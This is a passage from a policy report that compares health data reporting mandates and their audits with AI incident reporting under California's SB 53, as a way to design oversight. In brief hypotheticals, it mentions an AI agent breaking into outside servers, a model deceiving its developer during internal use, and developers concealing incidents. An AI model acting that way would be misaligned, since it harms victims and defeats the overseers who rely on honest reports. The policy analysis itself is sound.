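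It is much less clear how much data these organisations exchange. In October 2025, HCAI's *California Data Exchange Framework Senate Bill 660 Implementation* (2025) described more than 4,400 participants as sharing information "securely and in real-time". That figure can't be used to measure compliance, because small medical practices, psychiatric hospitals and rural hospitals did not have to start exchanging data until the end of January 2026. Six months later, the state's advisory committee asked HCAI to distinguish signing from compliance and to establish how many organisations the law covers, according to HCAI's *DxF Stakeholder Advisory Committee Meeting 1 Minutes* (2026). Without that total, we can't tell whether the 4,400 participants are nearly all of the organisations covered or a modest fraction of them.

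At the same meeting, members of the public complained that some of the state's approved exchange networks had interrupted the flow of hospital admission and discharge data to one another, despite having signed the agreement. They asked for a way to settle such disputes and a requirement to give notice of any interruption.

California has since added pressure through a 2025 law, SB 660. As of 1 July 2026, an organisation must sign the agreement before it can contract for health services with the state's Medicaid agency, its public employees' benefits system or its insurance marketplace. From January 2027, HCAI must publish the names of organisations that may be breaking the agreement, and it can refer them to the agencies that license them. Any further penalties depend on advice from the committee and money from the legislature.

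Insurers have begun to pass the pressure on to providers. *Action Required*, a notice from the health insurer Wellcare, tells them to sign or face corrective action. But the contracting rule covers only signing, so it leaves open whether the new law increases the exchange of data. Organisations were already signing in large numbers, though HCAI still planned to contact some that had not, according to its *DxF Stakeholder Advisory Committee Meeting 2 Minutes* (2026).

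### Signed, connected or usable?

In both states, an official could easily report a high compliance rate by choosing which step to count. In North Carolina, signing an agreement counts as a good-faith effort. NC HIEA defines an organisation as "connected" only when it sends all the required data at least twice a day from every location that serves state-funded patients. In November 2022, 67% of the organisations on the state's list had signed or connected, but only 40% had connected.

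Even a live connection may carry poor data. The authority's March 2026 slides list missing fields, inaccurate entries, local codes in place of standard ones, and unannounced changes to a provider's software. North Carolina uses an outside validation programme, which checks a data stream from end to end, to find out which data others can rely on. Five streams passed in the 2025 round, according to NC HIEA (2025). They covered about 1,400 facilities, while NC HIEA's *Roadmap 2030* puts the number connected at more than 8,000. The other facilities' data may be good, but they were not validated in that round.

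AI reporting has similar steps. A developer can publish a safety framework, which is roughly like signing the agreement, and file the reports it owes, which is like connecting. Those reports may still not contain enough for an official to act on, because SB 53 sets a low standard by requiring a "short and plain statement" of an incident.

### What is known about compliance with AI laws?

Under SB 53, the public can check whether a large developer has a framework on its website and publishes a transparency report when it releases a model. Checking whether the developer follows its framework is harder, because much of the evidence stays inside the company.

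Outsiders can't calculate a compliance rate for critical safety incidents, because the reports are confidential and California's first annual summary is not due until 2027. Even a summary that listed no incidents would be ambiguous, because an event as serious as the Hugging Face break-in can fall below the reporting threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) lists decisions California still faces as it starts to implement SB 53, including how to sort the incident information it receives and which companies the policy should cover. North Carolina had the same difficulty with coverage because it lacked a list of providers. The list should be much easier to draw up for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, but a regulator still needs to settle it before it can say who has failed to report.

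The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine the models' developers until August 2026. Compliance in that first year is therefore weak evidence of how developers respond to the threat of a fine.

### How large is a $1 million fine?

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, one maximum fine would equal 0.08% of quarterly revenue, or less than two hours' worth.

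The EU ties its maximum fine to company size. Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $5 billion in turnover could be fined up to $150 million.

The more Medicare pays a hospital, the more the hospital loses if it fails the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program. Suppose a hospital has $400 million in annual revenue, including $100 million from Medicare inpatient care, and Medicare's rates are due to rise by 3%. If the hospital fails the program, it loses three quarters of that increase, or 2.25% of its Medicare inpatient payments, which comes to $2.25 million for the year.

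| Penalty | Organisation in the example | Cost | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | AI developer with $5 billion in revenue | $1 million | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act, maximum | The same developer | $150 million | 3% |
| Medicare payment cut | Hospital with $400 million in revenue | $2.25 million | 0.56% |

In this example the hospital pays more than twice as much as the developer, although its revenue is less than a tenth as large, so its penalty is 28 times larger as a share of revenue. The hospital's penalty is also more certain, because Medicare applies the cut by formula when a hospital misses the required score, whereas a state must discover that an AI company hid an incident and then prove it.

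How a law counts violations can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of delay as a separate violation, so a report filed 90 days late could bring a penalty of up to $90 million.

### Do companies fear other things more than fines?

A small fine might still be enough if breaking the law has other consequences. A developer caught hiding an incident could lose customers, staff and the trust of officials. If the incident later hurt people, their lawyers could use the concealment against the developer, and damages could far exceed $1 million. Governments that buy AI can also refuse to sign contracts with developers that don't report.

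Experience in US health IT offers some support for this view. Thousands of Californian organisations signed the data sharing agreement when there was no fine, and all of North Carolina's hospitals connected although the state never withheld any money. But neither case had a comparison group like the one in the HITECH study, so it is hard to tell how much was due to reputation, to subsidies, or to large hospitals already having the software and their own reasons to share records.

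Procurement looks like the most promising of these pressures, because a government can easily check for a missing signature or report before a contract begins. But North Carolina's experience shows that this pressure fails when the government can't do without the supplier. A state that depends on the only clinic in a rural county will hesitate to cut it off, and a defence agency that depends on one company's model might hesitate too.

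Reputation and litigation are less dependable incentives for incident reports. A company faces bad publicity and lawsuits if its concealment comes to light, but an honest report may also create bad publicity and evidence for a lawsuit, which gives the company a reason to conceal. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how likely the company thinks it is that someone else will find out. Others are almost certain to notice an overdue framework, but may be very unlikely to learn of an incident that only the developer's own monitoring system recorded. A larger fine would not help much in that case either, unless the regulator could discover the incident for itself.

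## How complete, accurate and timely are compelled health data?

Health agencies can often find out what went unreported because hospitals and laboratories also keep records for purposes such as treatment and billing. Researchers have used these records for decades to measure how much of the required information reaches agencies. The share ranges from nearly all to almost none, and the law explains only part of the variation.

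### How many cases reach the health department?

*Completeness of notifiable infectious disease reporting in the United States* (Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose, 2002) combined 33 studies from 1970 to 1999, which gave 56 estimates for 21 diseases. Completeness, the share of cases reported to the authorities, ranged from 9% to 99% and depended more on the disease than on the study's location, period or design. It averaged 79% for AIDS, sexually transmitted diseases and tuberculosis, and 49% for all the other diseases. This difference may be partly because health departments have long had dedicated staff for those first three groups.

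North Carolina did much worse. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) checked the state's database for patients whom eight large health systems had given a diagnosis code for one of 53 reportable diseases. From 2000 to 2006, completeness was below 50% for 49 of the diseases. The estimates for the other four were higher, but the database contained none of the patients with those diseases, and the estimates came from a statistical model that used information from similar diseases. Among diseases with any reports, salmonellosis had the highest completeness, at 45%, while meningococcal disease, which can kill within a day, was at 21%.

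But diagnosis codes are an unreliable measure of actual cases. The hospitals' codes included nine cases of smallpox, a disease eradicated decades earlier. In a separate check against medical records, only 29% of patients with a tuberculosis code met the case definition. The study found 1,439 tuberculosis codes and 100 reports, a completeness of 7%. If 29% of those codes were right, there were about 417 real cases, and completeness was about 24%.

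Miscoding probably isn't the only reason for the low reporting rates. Sickbert-Bennett and colleagues found that diseases with a simple laboratory definition had higher reporting rates. A stool culture largely settles whether someone has salmonellosis. Toxic shock syndrome requires at least four symptoms and has no single confirming test, and its reporting was 3% complete. In 1998, North Carolina began requiring laboratories, as well as doctors, to report most diseases. Reporting rose afterwards, but only to about 10% of all coded cases. In the study's model, health systems that assigned reporting to particular staff did not have a statistically significant advantage over the others.

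Much of the loss can happen before any reporting duty applies. CDC's training text *Lesson 5* follows 100 *Shigella* infections, using figures that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 1977.

| Step | Out of 100 infections | Days since symptoms began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has symptoms | 76 | |
| Patient sees a doctor | 28 | |
| Doctor takes a culture | 9 | 7 |
| Culture is positive | 7 | 10 |
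| Local health department receives a report | 6 | 11 |
| CDC receives a report | 6 | 29 |

Six of the seven confirmed cases reached the health department, so an evaluator with only laboratory records would put completeness at 86%. Measured against all infections, completeness was 6%. More testing could have recovered many of the missing cases, while a harsher reporting law could have recovered only one. The longest delay, 18 days, was between the local department receiving the report and CDC receiving it.

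An AI developer's monitoring system has the same role as the stool culture. If the system misses most incidents, the developer can report every incident it knows about and comply fully with the law, but the regulator still won't know about most of what happened.

### What did automation change?

People forget to send reports, or don't know that they should, so an obvious remedy is to automate them. Overhage, Grannis and McDonald (2008), in *A Comparison of the Completeness and Timeliness of Automated Electronic Laboratory Reporting*, tested this in Indianapolis with data from the first three months of 2001. Nine of the county's 13 hospitals were already sending laboratory results to an HIE. Software compared the code for each test and result with CDC's table of notifiable conditions and stored every match in a database. Doctors and laboratories kept sending paper reports as usual, so the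 researchers could match the two sets of reports by patient and condition.

Of 4,785 different reports, the electronic system produced 4,625 and the paper system 944. Overhage and colleagues put the gain at 4.4 times, but their printed counts give 4.9.

But some of the extra reports were not new cases. The software wrongly reported four patients as having Ebola because it misread organism names that laboratories had typed as free text. It also reported 22 women as having rubella because routine pregnancy tests showed antibodies, which could have come from a vaccine. It reported patients with known hepatitis B again whenever a doctor repeated the test. The health department therefore learned of far more real cases but also had more work sorting through the reports.

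The study's completeness figure for the electronic system, above 95%, has another weakness. Its denominator includes only reports that appeared on at least one list, so a case on no list doesn't count as missed. A stricter check is the share of paper reports that also arrived electronically, which was 818 of 944, or 87%.

On average, those 818 reports arrived 7.9 days earlier electronically than on paper. Nearly all of that gain came from chlamydia (10 days) and hepatitis C (5.5 days), two common infections for which a week matters less. Electronic reporting saved no time on the infections that can signal a contaminated food supply. Shigellosis reports arrived no earlier, and the few electronic reports of salmonellosis and *E. coli* O157 came a day later than the paper ones. The HIE passed on only final results, and for some gut infections a state laboratory had examined the sample before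 the hospital issued its final result.

Electronic reporting brought smaller or different gains elsewhere. *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* (Panackal, Tsui and colleagues, 2002) found that electronic reports from eight Pennsylvania hospitals arrived a median of four days earlier than ordinary ones. Completeness was only 74%, against 65% for the ordinary system, and the margins of error overlapped. In Kansas City in 2002, health officials received 144 laboratory reports by both routes and another 213 only electronically, according to *Multijurisdictional Approach to Biosurveillance, Kansas City*. Overhage and colleagues also describe an earlier system in Hawaii that more than doubled the number of reports, even though it did not work almost a third of the time.

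The gap between laboratories and clinics was still there years later. *Completeness and timeliness of notifiable disease reporting* (Dixon, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined about 9,000 cases at a large county health department. Laboratories had reported 84% of the cases, while doctors and clinics had reported 19%. Laboratory reports arrived about two days after diagnosis, and clinic reports took a week.

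### Why do required fields stay empty?

Clinics reported less often than laboratories but sent more detail. In the data that Dixon and colleagues studied, clinics filled in 12 of 15 fields more often than laboratories did. Similarly, paper reports in the Indianapolis study included the patient's telephone number more often than electronic reports did (70% versus 54%), and also the doctor's surname (83% versus 56%). The electronic reports were more complete for items that a laboratory needs for its own work, such as the patient's sex and the date of the sample.

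A health department that wants to trace contacts has to telephone the patient, but the laboratory has usually never met the patient and knows only what came with the sample.

COVID-19 reporting ran into the same problem on a national scale. The CARES Act of March 2020 required laboratories to report every COVID-19 test result, and federal guidance made race and ethnicity required fields from that August. Health departments still received large numbers of results without them. The information could disappear at several points:

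- the testing site might not ask, or the patient might decline to answer;
- the order form might have no space for the answer;
- the laboratory's software might not store it or pass it on;
- the state's system might not recognise the code.

Laboratories could also enter "unknown", which filled the field but gave epidemiologists no information. Laboratories had the legal duty but little power to fix the first two problems.

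Electronic case reports should help, since the patient's record often contains what the laboratory lacks, but software can't extract data that nobody entered. *Notifiable condition reporting practices* found that the main obstacle for the clinic staff it studied was accessing the data quickly without interrupting their normal work.

A law that required an AI developer to report how many people an incident affected could have the same problem. If the incident happened in a product that another company built on the model, that company would probably have the user records. A regulator would do better to ask that company directly, or to require the developer to write contracts that oblige such companies to provide the number.

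### What do audits find?

Many states require hospitals to report bloodstream infections caused by germs that enter through a central line, which is a tube that runs into a large vein. Hospitals report to a CDC database using CDC's definition, and state health departments have repeatedly run validation audits of these reports.

Connecticut's 30 acute care hospitals had to start reporting central line-associated bloodstream infections in January 2008, each from one intensive care unit. *Validation of the surveillance and reporting of central line-associated bloodstream infection data* (Backman, Melchreit and Rodriguez, 2010) checked the reports for October to December. Backman, a nurse at the state health department, started from a list of every positive blood culture from patients in those units. She read these patients' charts without knowing which infections the hospitals had reported,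 and a hospital epidemiologist reviewed the cases that she or the hospitals had identified.

An audit found 48 central line infections that met the definition. The hospitals had reported 23 of them and missed 25, and had also reported four that didn't meet the definition. The audited infection rate was 3.51 per 1,000 days of central line use, 78% higher than the rate the hospitals had reported.

A regulator who sees only the overall error rate can miss a failure like this. Auditors disagreed with the hospitals about 29 of 476 possible infections, an error rate of only 6%. The rate was low because most of the 476 were plainly not central line infections and were easy to classify correctly.

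Backman and colleagues blame most of the missed cases on misunderstanding. The most common mistake was deciding that an infection had started elsewhere in the body when the chart lacked the evidence of another infection that the rules required. In half of the hospitals, an infectious disease specialist with no training in the reporting rules made the final decision. Deliberate underreporting is hard to rule out, since the auditors learned the reasons for the mistakes partly from the staff who made them, and most of the mistakes made the hospitals look safer. But three hospitals that had used the CDC system for years before the mandate also missed infections, which suggests that the rules were hard to apply. The audit is also an imperfect standard, because a different team might have judged some charts differently.

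According to Justia's *2020 New York Laws* (2020), New York requires its health department to audit hospitals' infection data, which makes the state a useful test of whether auditing improves reporting. According to *Trends in validity of central line-associated bloodstream infection surveillance data* (2013), the state audited an average of 79% of reporting hospitals each year from 2007 to 2010. Specificity, the share of non-infections that hospitals correctly left out, rose from 90% to 99%, but the share of real infections that they reported stayed at about 71%. In medical intensive care units, that share was only 46% in 2010, according to a blog post on the study, *More on CLABSI validation* (2013).

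Four years of audits coincided with far fewer false reports but no fewer missed infections, possibly because a hospital can remove a false report by rereading the definition but has to search for an infection it missed. Hospitals also had more to gain from removing reported infections than from finding missed ones.

Connecticut's later results look much better. Cullum, Connolly and colleagues audited 2017 data from seven hospitals and found only one missed central line infection, for a sensitivity of 98.9% (*Validation of Selected Healthcare-Associated Infection (HAI) Reporting in Connecticut Hospitals*, 2019). By then the hospitals used software to search their records for infections, and Medicare payments depended partly on the reports.

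Hospitals probably improved, but the rise from 48% to 98.9% doesn't show by how much, because the two audits selected cases differently. In 2008 the state checked all 30 hospitals and worked from every positive blood culture in the units that had to report. The 2017 audit took up to 20 reported infections and about 40 unreported candidates from each hospital. If a hospital had hundreds of unreported candidates, the auditors would have missed most of any infections among them, and the 98.9% would be too high.

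The software helped less with infections after colon surgery. Hospitals missed 13 of them in the 2017 audit, more than for the other four types of infection combined. These infections often have no culture to search for, and staff have to follow the patient for 30 days, including visits to the surgeon's office.

*State health department validations of central line-associated bloodstream infection events* (Bagchi, Watkins and colleagues, 2018) collected audits by at least 23 states and found that hospitals had reported 83% of central line infections on average. For urinary infections from catheters, the figure was 88% across at least 19 states. *Accuracy of catheter-associated urinary tract infections* reports that the error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.4% after CDC changed the definition in 2015. That drop fits the view that definitions cause many of the errors, although hospitals' software and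 training were also changing in those years.

An audit can also be too easy to pass. Almost 99% of the hospitals that CMS checked for its 2016 quality payments passed, according to HHS OIG's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017). But CMS chose every hospital in its targeted sample for reasons other than odd-looking data, and HHS OIG concluded that this made the audit less likely to catch hospitals manipulating their figures.

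For AI incidents, the closest equivalent to the list of blood cultures is a developer's raw log of what its models did. Auditors would need the full log or a random sample of it, because a list of events the company had already judged suspicious would omit any it had overlooked. The log would also need to be searchable. Cullum and colleagues complain that some hospitals gave them each patient's record as one large PDF, sometimes thousands of pages long.

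### How can a regulator estimate what nobody reported?

Without access to the logs, a regulator could try capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. Suppose that over a year developers report six incidents, affected outsiders (such as companies whose servers an AI agent broke into) report five, and two incidents appear on both lists. The regulator then knows of nine different incidents. Developers reported two of the outsiders' five, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so six incidents are on neither list.

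In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents and m on both, the estimate is n₁n₂/m. This tends to be too high when the numbers are small, and it fails when the lists don't overlap at all. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (7 × 6)/3 − 1 = 13

Even the corrected figure is very uncertain. The usual 95% range runs up to about 20, and the lower end can't be below the nine incidents already known. A single match more or less changes the answer a great deal:

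| Incidents on both lists | Different incidents known | Simple estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | none | 41 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 9.5 |

The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and define incidents the same way, that every report describes a real incident, and that the regulator can tell when two reports describe the same incident. At least one of the lists must give every incident the same chance of appearing, and an incident's appearance on one list must not affect its chance of appearing on the other.

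That last assumption, independence, would often fail. A company that discovers a break-in may tell the developer, which then files its own report. Both sides are also more likely to notice a dramatic incident than a quiet one. Either effect produces too many matches, so the estimate is too low and falsely reassures the regulator. But if a developer decides not to report because the victim already has, there are too few matches and the estimate is too high.

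False records also distort estimates of completeness. Arakaki, Ngai and Weiss (2016), in *Completeness of Neisseria meningitidis reporting in New York City, 1989–2010*, compared 1,300 patients reported to the health department with 1,525 in a hospital database. Only 631 were on both lists, which implies a total of about 3,140 cases, of which 41% were reported. But when the researchers checked charts from 2008 to 2010, a third of the hospital records lacked documentation of the disease. False records rarely match a record on the other list, so they raise the estimated total and make reporting look less complete than it was.

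Capture-recapture can estimate how many break-ins AI developers fail to report, but its biggest limit for AI is that it can't count incidents that have no chance of reaching the outsiders' list. If a model deceives its developer during internal use, no victim outside the company will know about it. For such incidents, the second source would have to be someone with inside access, such as an auditor, an outside evaluator or an employee.

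Having several kinds of reporter helps capture incidents that have effects outside the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. California already accepts incident reports from the public, and New York will do so once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there may be a second list of incidents to compare with the developers' reports. The comparison would be of little use unless officials read the public's reports, which neither state requires, and recorded enough detail to match the two sets.

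### Would coded reports work better than free text?

An official can sort SB 53 reports by date and by whether internal use was involved, but has to read the rest. That is manageable if there are only a few reports a year, and a narrative can describe a kind of incident that nobody foresaw when writing the form.

Incidents described in free text are hard to count or match. Laboratories in the Indianapolis study often reported a negative stool culture as "no Shigella, salmonella, or E coli O157", and software that searched for the names of bacteria would have wrongly counted three infections. A modern language model would not make that mistake, and could sort incident narratives into categories quite well. But it could not supply facts that the developer left out, such as which version of its model was involved or how long the incident lasted.

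A coded report would have separate fields for these facts, with fixed choices where possible. If reports were also machine-generated, the developer's monitoring system would create one whenever a defined event occurred, as the Indianapolis software did when it found a matching test result. No employee would have to decide whether to report, and the system could record when the event happened, when it detected the event and when it sent the report.

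An SB 53 report is due within 15 days of discovery but doesn't have to include the date of discovery, so California can't tell from the report alone whether the developer filed it late. A time stamp from the monitoring system would largely resolve this, provided that the developer couldn't alter it.

Machine-generated reports also contain errors. A Swiss system for detecting central line infections in six hospital networks found 86.5% of the infections that manual reviewers found, and 13% of its alerts were false, according to *First results of a national deployment*. That is about as complete as the average US hospital's reporting, but with more false alarms. Software can also distort trends. When the Indianapolis team programmed its system to recognize another way that laboratories write the name of one resistant bacterium, the number of recorded cases rose sharply, though the infection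 had not suddenly spread. Connecticut's auditors found infections that staff had entered correctly but that never reached CDC because of a faulty upload.

Some AI incidents suit automatic reporting better than others. Unauthorised copying of a model's weights leaves a fairly definite trace, like a positive culture. Deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", as state law requires, is more like diagnosing toxic shock, because someone has to weigh several signs together. A sensible form would have coded fields for the model, the type of event, the times and how the developer detected it, plus a narrative in which the developer explains its judgement. Automatic alerts could cover a short list of definite events at a much lower threshold than the law now sets, and staff at the developer or the agency could weed out false alarms.

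## Could government agencies receive and use what was sent?

An agency that wants automatic alerts needs a system that can receive them and staff who understand them. US health departments often lacked such a system, even after hospitals had the software to send data. *Barriers to hospital electronic public health reporting and implications for the COVID-19 pandemic* (Holmgren, Apathy and Adler-Milstein, 2020) uses the American Hospital Association's 2018 survey, which asked hospitals what obstructed their electronic reporting. The most common answer, from 41.2% of hospitals, was that the public health agency could not receive the data electronically.

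They then compared these answers with forecasts of where COVID-19 patients would need the most beds. In 31 of the regions with the greatest projected need, more than half of the hospitals said their agency could not receive electronic data.

The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a hospital with a faulty connection might blame the receiving agency. But the figures are consistent with what is known about funding. Under HITECH, the federal government spent billions of dollars on hospitals' software, and Holmgren and colleagues point out that Congress made no matching investment in the agencies that were supposed to receive the data.

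Congress has since given CDC more than $1 billion to modernise public health data, but the problem persists. *Public Health Data Exchange Through Health Information Exchange Organizations* surveyed 66 HIEs in the first half of 2023 about what hindered their reporting to public health agencies "to a great extent". Limited funding from the agency was the most common answer, at 32%. Smaller shares named the agency's lack of staff (17%), its inability to process their messages (15%) and its inability to receive them (11%). The 11% can't be compared with the 41.2% to measure progress, because the 2023 survey asked HIEs instead of hospitals and counted only severe problems.

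An agency can sometimes solve the problem by converting the data itself. The health department of the US Virgin Islands runs CDC's disease surveillance software, which accepts only HL7 messages in a particular format. Many local hospitals and laboratories have old systems that can't produce them. According to *US Virgin Islands Launches Modernized NBS 7 Disease Surveillance System*, the department upgraded its software and wrote programs that translate whatever a facility can send, including simple spreadsheet files, into the right format. Facilities there can now report electronically.

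### The network that Congress ordered in 2006

The federal health department, HHS, has been slow to meet its own legal duties over data. In 2006 Congress told it to build a nationwide electronic network that would show the state of a public health emergency in close to real time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the network still did not exist. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) says this was partly because HHS had not made the work a priority or decided which of its divisions was in charge.

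A 2019 law had repeated the demand and added deadlines, including 24 December 2020 for a strategy and implementation plan. HHS began drafting a work plan only during GAO's review, and gave no date for finishing the plan. GAO surveyed 56 state and territorial health officials, and 43 replied. The lessons they most often wanted HHS to learn were to standardise reporting, consult states early and build the shared infrastructure that the law already required.

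GAO made 12 recommendations, and HHS agreed with ten. All 12 were still open in February 2026. In 2023, HHS had told GAO that its emergency preparedness office and CDC were leading the work jointly, though no single document set out who did what. It also said it needed more money and was using HHS Protect, a data platform it had launched during the pandemic, as the common picture for emergencies. By 2026, HHS was working on an "action plan" with no confirmed completion date.

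HHS can remove a hospital from Medicare for failing to send its weekly figures. No one can impose a comparable penalty on HHS for failing to use the data, and GAO can only keep its recommendations open. The AI laws have the same imbalance, since they set fines for developers that don't report but not for agencies that don't use the reports.

### COVID-19 hospital reporting

Early in the pandemic, hospitals sent daily counts of beds and COVID-19 patients to CDC through the database that collects reports of central line infections. On 10 July 2020, HHS told them that from 15 July they must instead report through their state or a portal run by a private company, TeleTracking. The figures would go into HHS Protect.

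Officials said that CDC's system was about a week behind and too hard to adapt. Critics objected that, in the middle of a surge, HHS was sidelining the agency with the most experience of disease data in favour of a contractor that had not done this before. A former CDC surveillance chief, now at Virginia Tech, told NPR (2020) that accurate counts matter because, if every intensive care bed in a town is taken, ambulance crews have to drive new patients to the next town or county, and someone has to know which hospitals there have room. HHS stood by its decision, and a spokesperson told NPR that some hospital associations and states had had "difficulty", but that the department had worked quickly to fix errors and was pleased with the "actionable data" it was getting.

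At first HHS had no strong legal way to make hospitals report, though it had some leverage because it was using the counts to allocate remdesivir, an antiviral drug then in short supply. In September 2020 CMS made daily reporting a condition of participation in Medicare and Medicaid. In October it set out a series of warnings for hospitals that did not report, leading to expulsion after about three months.

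*Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, an overview of the year's work on pandemic data, dates near-universal compliance to December 2020. It says it is unsurprising that compliance took a long time and some pressure, since about 6,000 hospitals each had to report dozens of items while short of staff. The threat probably helped. CMS pays these hospitals, so it knew exactly which ones owed a report, and it already had a procedure for removing them. North Carolina lacked both that knowledge and such a procedure when it threatened to withhold funds over its exchange network. But every hospital faced the rule at once, so there is no comparison group, and some would have caught up anyway as they learned the new system.

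#### Were the figures any good?

In November 2020, when compliance was nearly complete, the journal Science published an investigation of the data for Wisconsin. HHS Protect showed 71% of the state's hospital beds filled on 16 November, while another federal system showed 91%, according to a summary in the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review. Science found that gaps like this were not unusual. HHS Protect's figures for intensive care beds and COVID-19 patients also often differed sharply from those in the other federal system, from the state's own data and from what hospitals were experiencing.

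HHS was using its data to decide where to send supplies, and some small Wisconsin hospitals were running short. The shortages may have had other causes, but an official who looked only at HHS Protect could have thought that Wisconsin had spare capacity.

GAO's *Public Health Emergencies* reported that state and public health organisations doubted the completeness and accuracy of some of the data. An earlier GAO review, from 2021, attributed much of the trouble to HHS's frequent changes to what hospitals had to send. *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* describes how slow it was to change a single item. Officials had to approve the change, write a new definition, explain it to thousands of hospitals, wait for them to alter their systems and then check the results again.

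HHS officials accepted some of this. They told GAO that collecting good data in an emergency requires outside validation and dialogue with the people who send the data. In January 2021, GAO had recommended that HHS set up an expert committee to review the reporting standards. HHS agreed, but GAO found that it had not done so by June.

HHS also started using HHS Protect and a contractor's cloud service before making sure that some basic security protections were in place, according to HHS OIG's *HHS Did Not Ensure Foundational Cybersecurity Controls Were in Place*. The inspector general withdrew the first version of this audit in August 2022 because some of what it had written about TeleTracking was wrong, and reissued it after more work.

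#### Who used them?

GAO found in 2021 that HHS had used the hospital data to deal with shortages and to inform the public. In December 2020, HHS began publishing figures for individual hospitals, which let local journalists and researchers see where beds were running out.

Epidemiologists had less use for the data. According to Nextgov's *HHS’ ‘Frequent and Significant Changes’ to COVID Data Reporting Left Hospitals Behind* (2021), their associations told GAO that members investigating cases did not use HHS Protect's capacity figures and relied on state and local records, which had more detail. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a count of occupied beds can help officials decide where to send ventilators even if it can't help investigators find out who infected whom. But an agency should know which decision it wants to make before it fixes the contents of a report.

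The collection went back to CDC in December 2022. The Medicare requirement expired at the end of April 2024, and reporting was voluntary for the next six months. The weekly requirement that began that November is far narrower than the pandemic version. Anyone using the figures to follow a trend has to account for each of these changes.

### Does anyone have to look at the data?

Prescription drug monitoring programmes are a cleaner test of whether holding data is enough. These are state databases to which pharmacies must report the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense. Before writing a prescription, a doctor can check whether other doctors have already prescribed these drugs to the patient. At first, few doctors checked. Some states then passed "must access" laws, which require prescribers to check the database in certain circumstances.

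*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2018) compared changes in Medicare patients' prescriptions between 2007 and 2013 in states with and without these laws. A database had no detectable effect where doctors were free to ignore it. Where they had to consult it, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by about 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by about 15%. The effects were larger in states that required checks broadly than in those that required them only when the doctor was suspicious.

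The study covers Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65 or disabled, and it measures signs of misuse. Fewer signs of misuse may not mean fewer overdoses. States that passed these laws were often tightening other opioid rules too. But the study separates the effect of sending data from the effect of requiring someone to look at it, which most studies of reporting don't do. Pharmacies were sending the data in both groups of states, but only one group required anyone to look at it.

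SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports but leaves open how the office should act on them. A doctor who checks the database is about to decide whether to prescribe, while an official who reads an AI incident report has no comparable immediate decision to make. California doesn't license frontier models, and SB 53 gives the office no power to pause one.

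A closer equivalent to a must-access law would require the state to check the reports as part of a decision it already makes. For example, the law could require a procurement office to check a developer's incident record before buying its model. The opioid results suggest that the office should check every time, not only when the developer already has a bad reputation.

### What can California do with a report?

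The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) mostly coordinates the response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes, but it also oversees the state's cybersecurity centre, which receives AI reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use risk summaries. Unlike many health departments in 2018, California can therefore receive what the law requires companies to send. This was the easy part, because there are only a handful of senders and the form has four items.

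The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave Cal OES only two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The office has 1,914 positions in all. The same page of the agenda lists a larger proposal, of three positions and $668,000, for a law on rescuing pets during evacuations. The administration said that late amendments to SB 53 had kept Cal OES's costs out of the estimates legislators saw while considering the bill. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million.

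Whether two people are enough depends on how much arrives. Suppose ten large developers each send a risk summary every quarter and the state receives five incident reports a year. Two people could closely read those 45 documents. But if the state lowered the threshold to cover near misses and accepted automatic alerts, and each developer's monitoring system sent ten a week, it would receive 5,200 alerts a year. Two people working 220 days a year would each have to handle about 12 a day, or one every 40 minutes, with no time for anything else. Software could do much of the initial sorting, but someone would still have to choose the rules and investigate the alerts they didn't filter out.

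Cal OES has struggled to replace the state's 911 network, a far bigger system for receiving urgent messages. When it began asking for money in 2018, it expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019. The office paused the project in late 2024, after reports of lost and misrouted calls at the first 23 dispatch centres to begin switching over, and now expects to finish in 2030. The pandemic caused some of the delay, and a web portal for AI reports is much simpler to build. But the Senate committee's staff noted that the office's earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems, which is worrying because the office will write the only public summary of AI incidents.

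Expertise may be harder to get than money, because the field is small and the companies that file the reports are recruiting from the same group of people as the office that reads them. Michael Chen, a contributor to *Trust but Verify*, has moved from Oxford to Cal OES. Another contributor has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

#### Asking a second question

Agencies usually need more information than a first report contains. When a health department receives a positive *Salmonella* result, its staff can call the laboratory, the doctor and the patient. SB 53's reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows Cal OES to pass a report on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not require developers to answer questions about what they sent.

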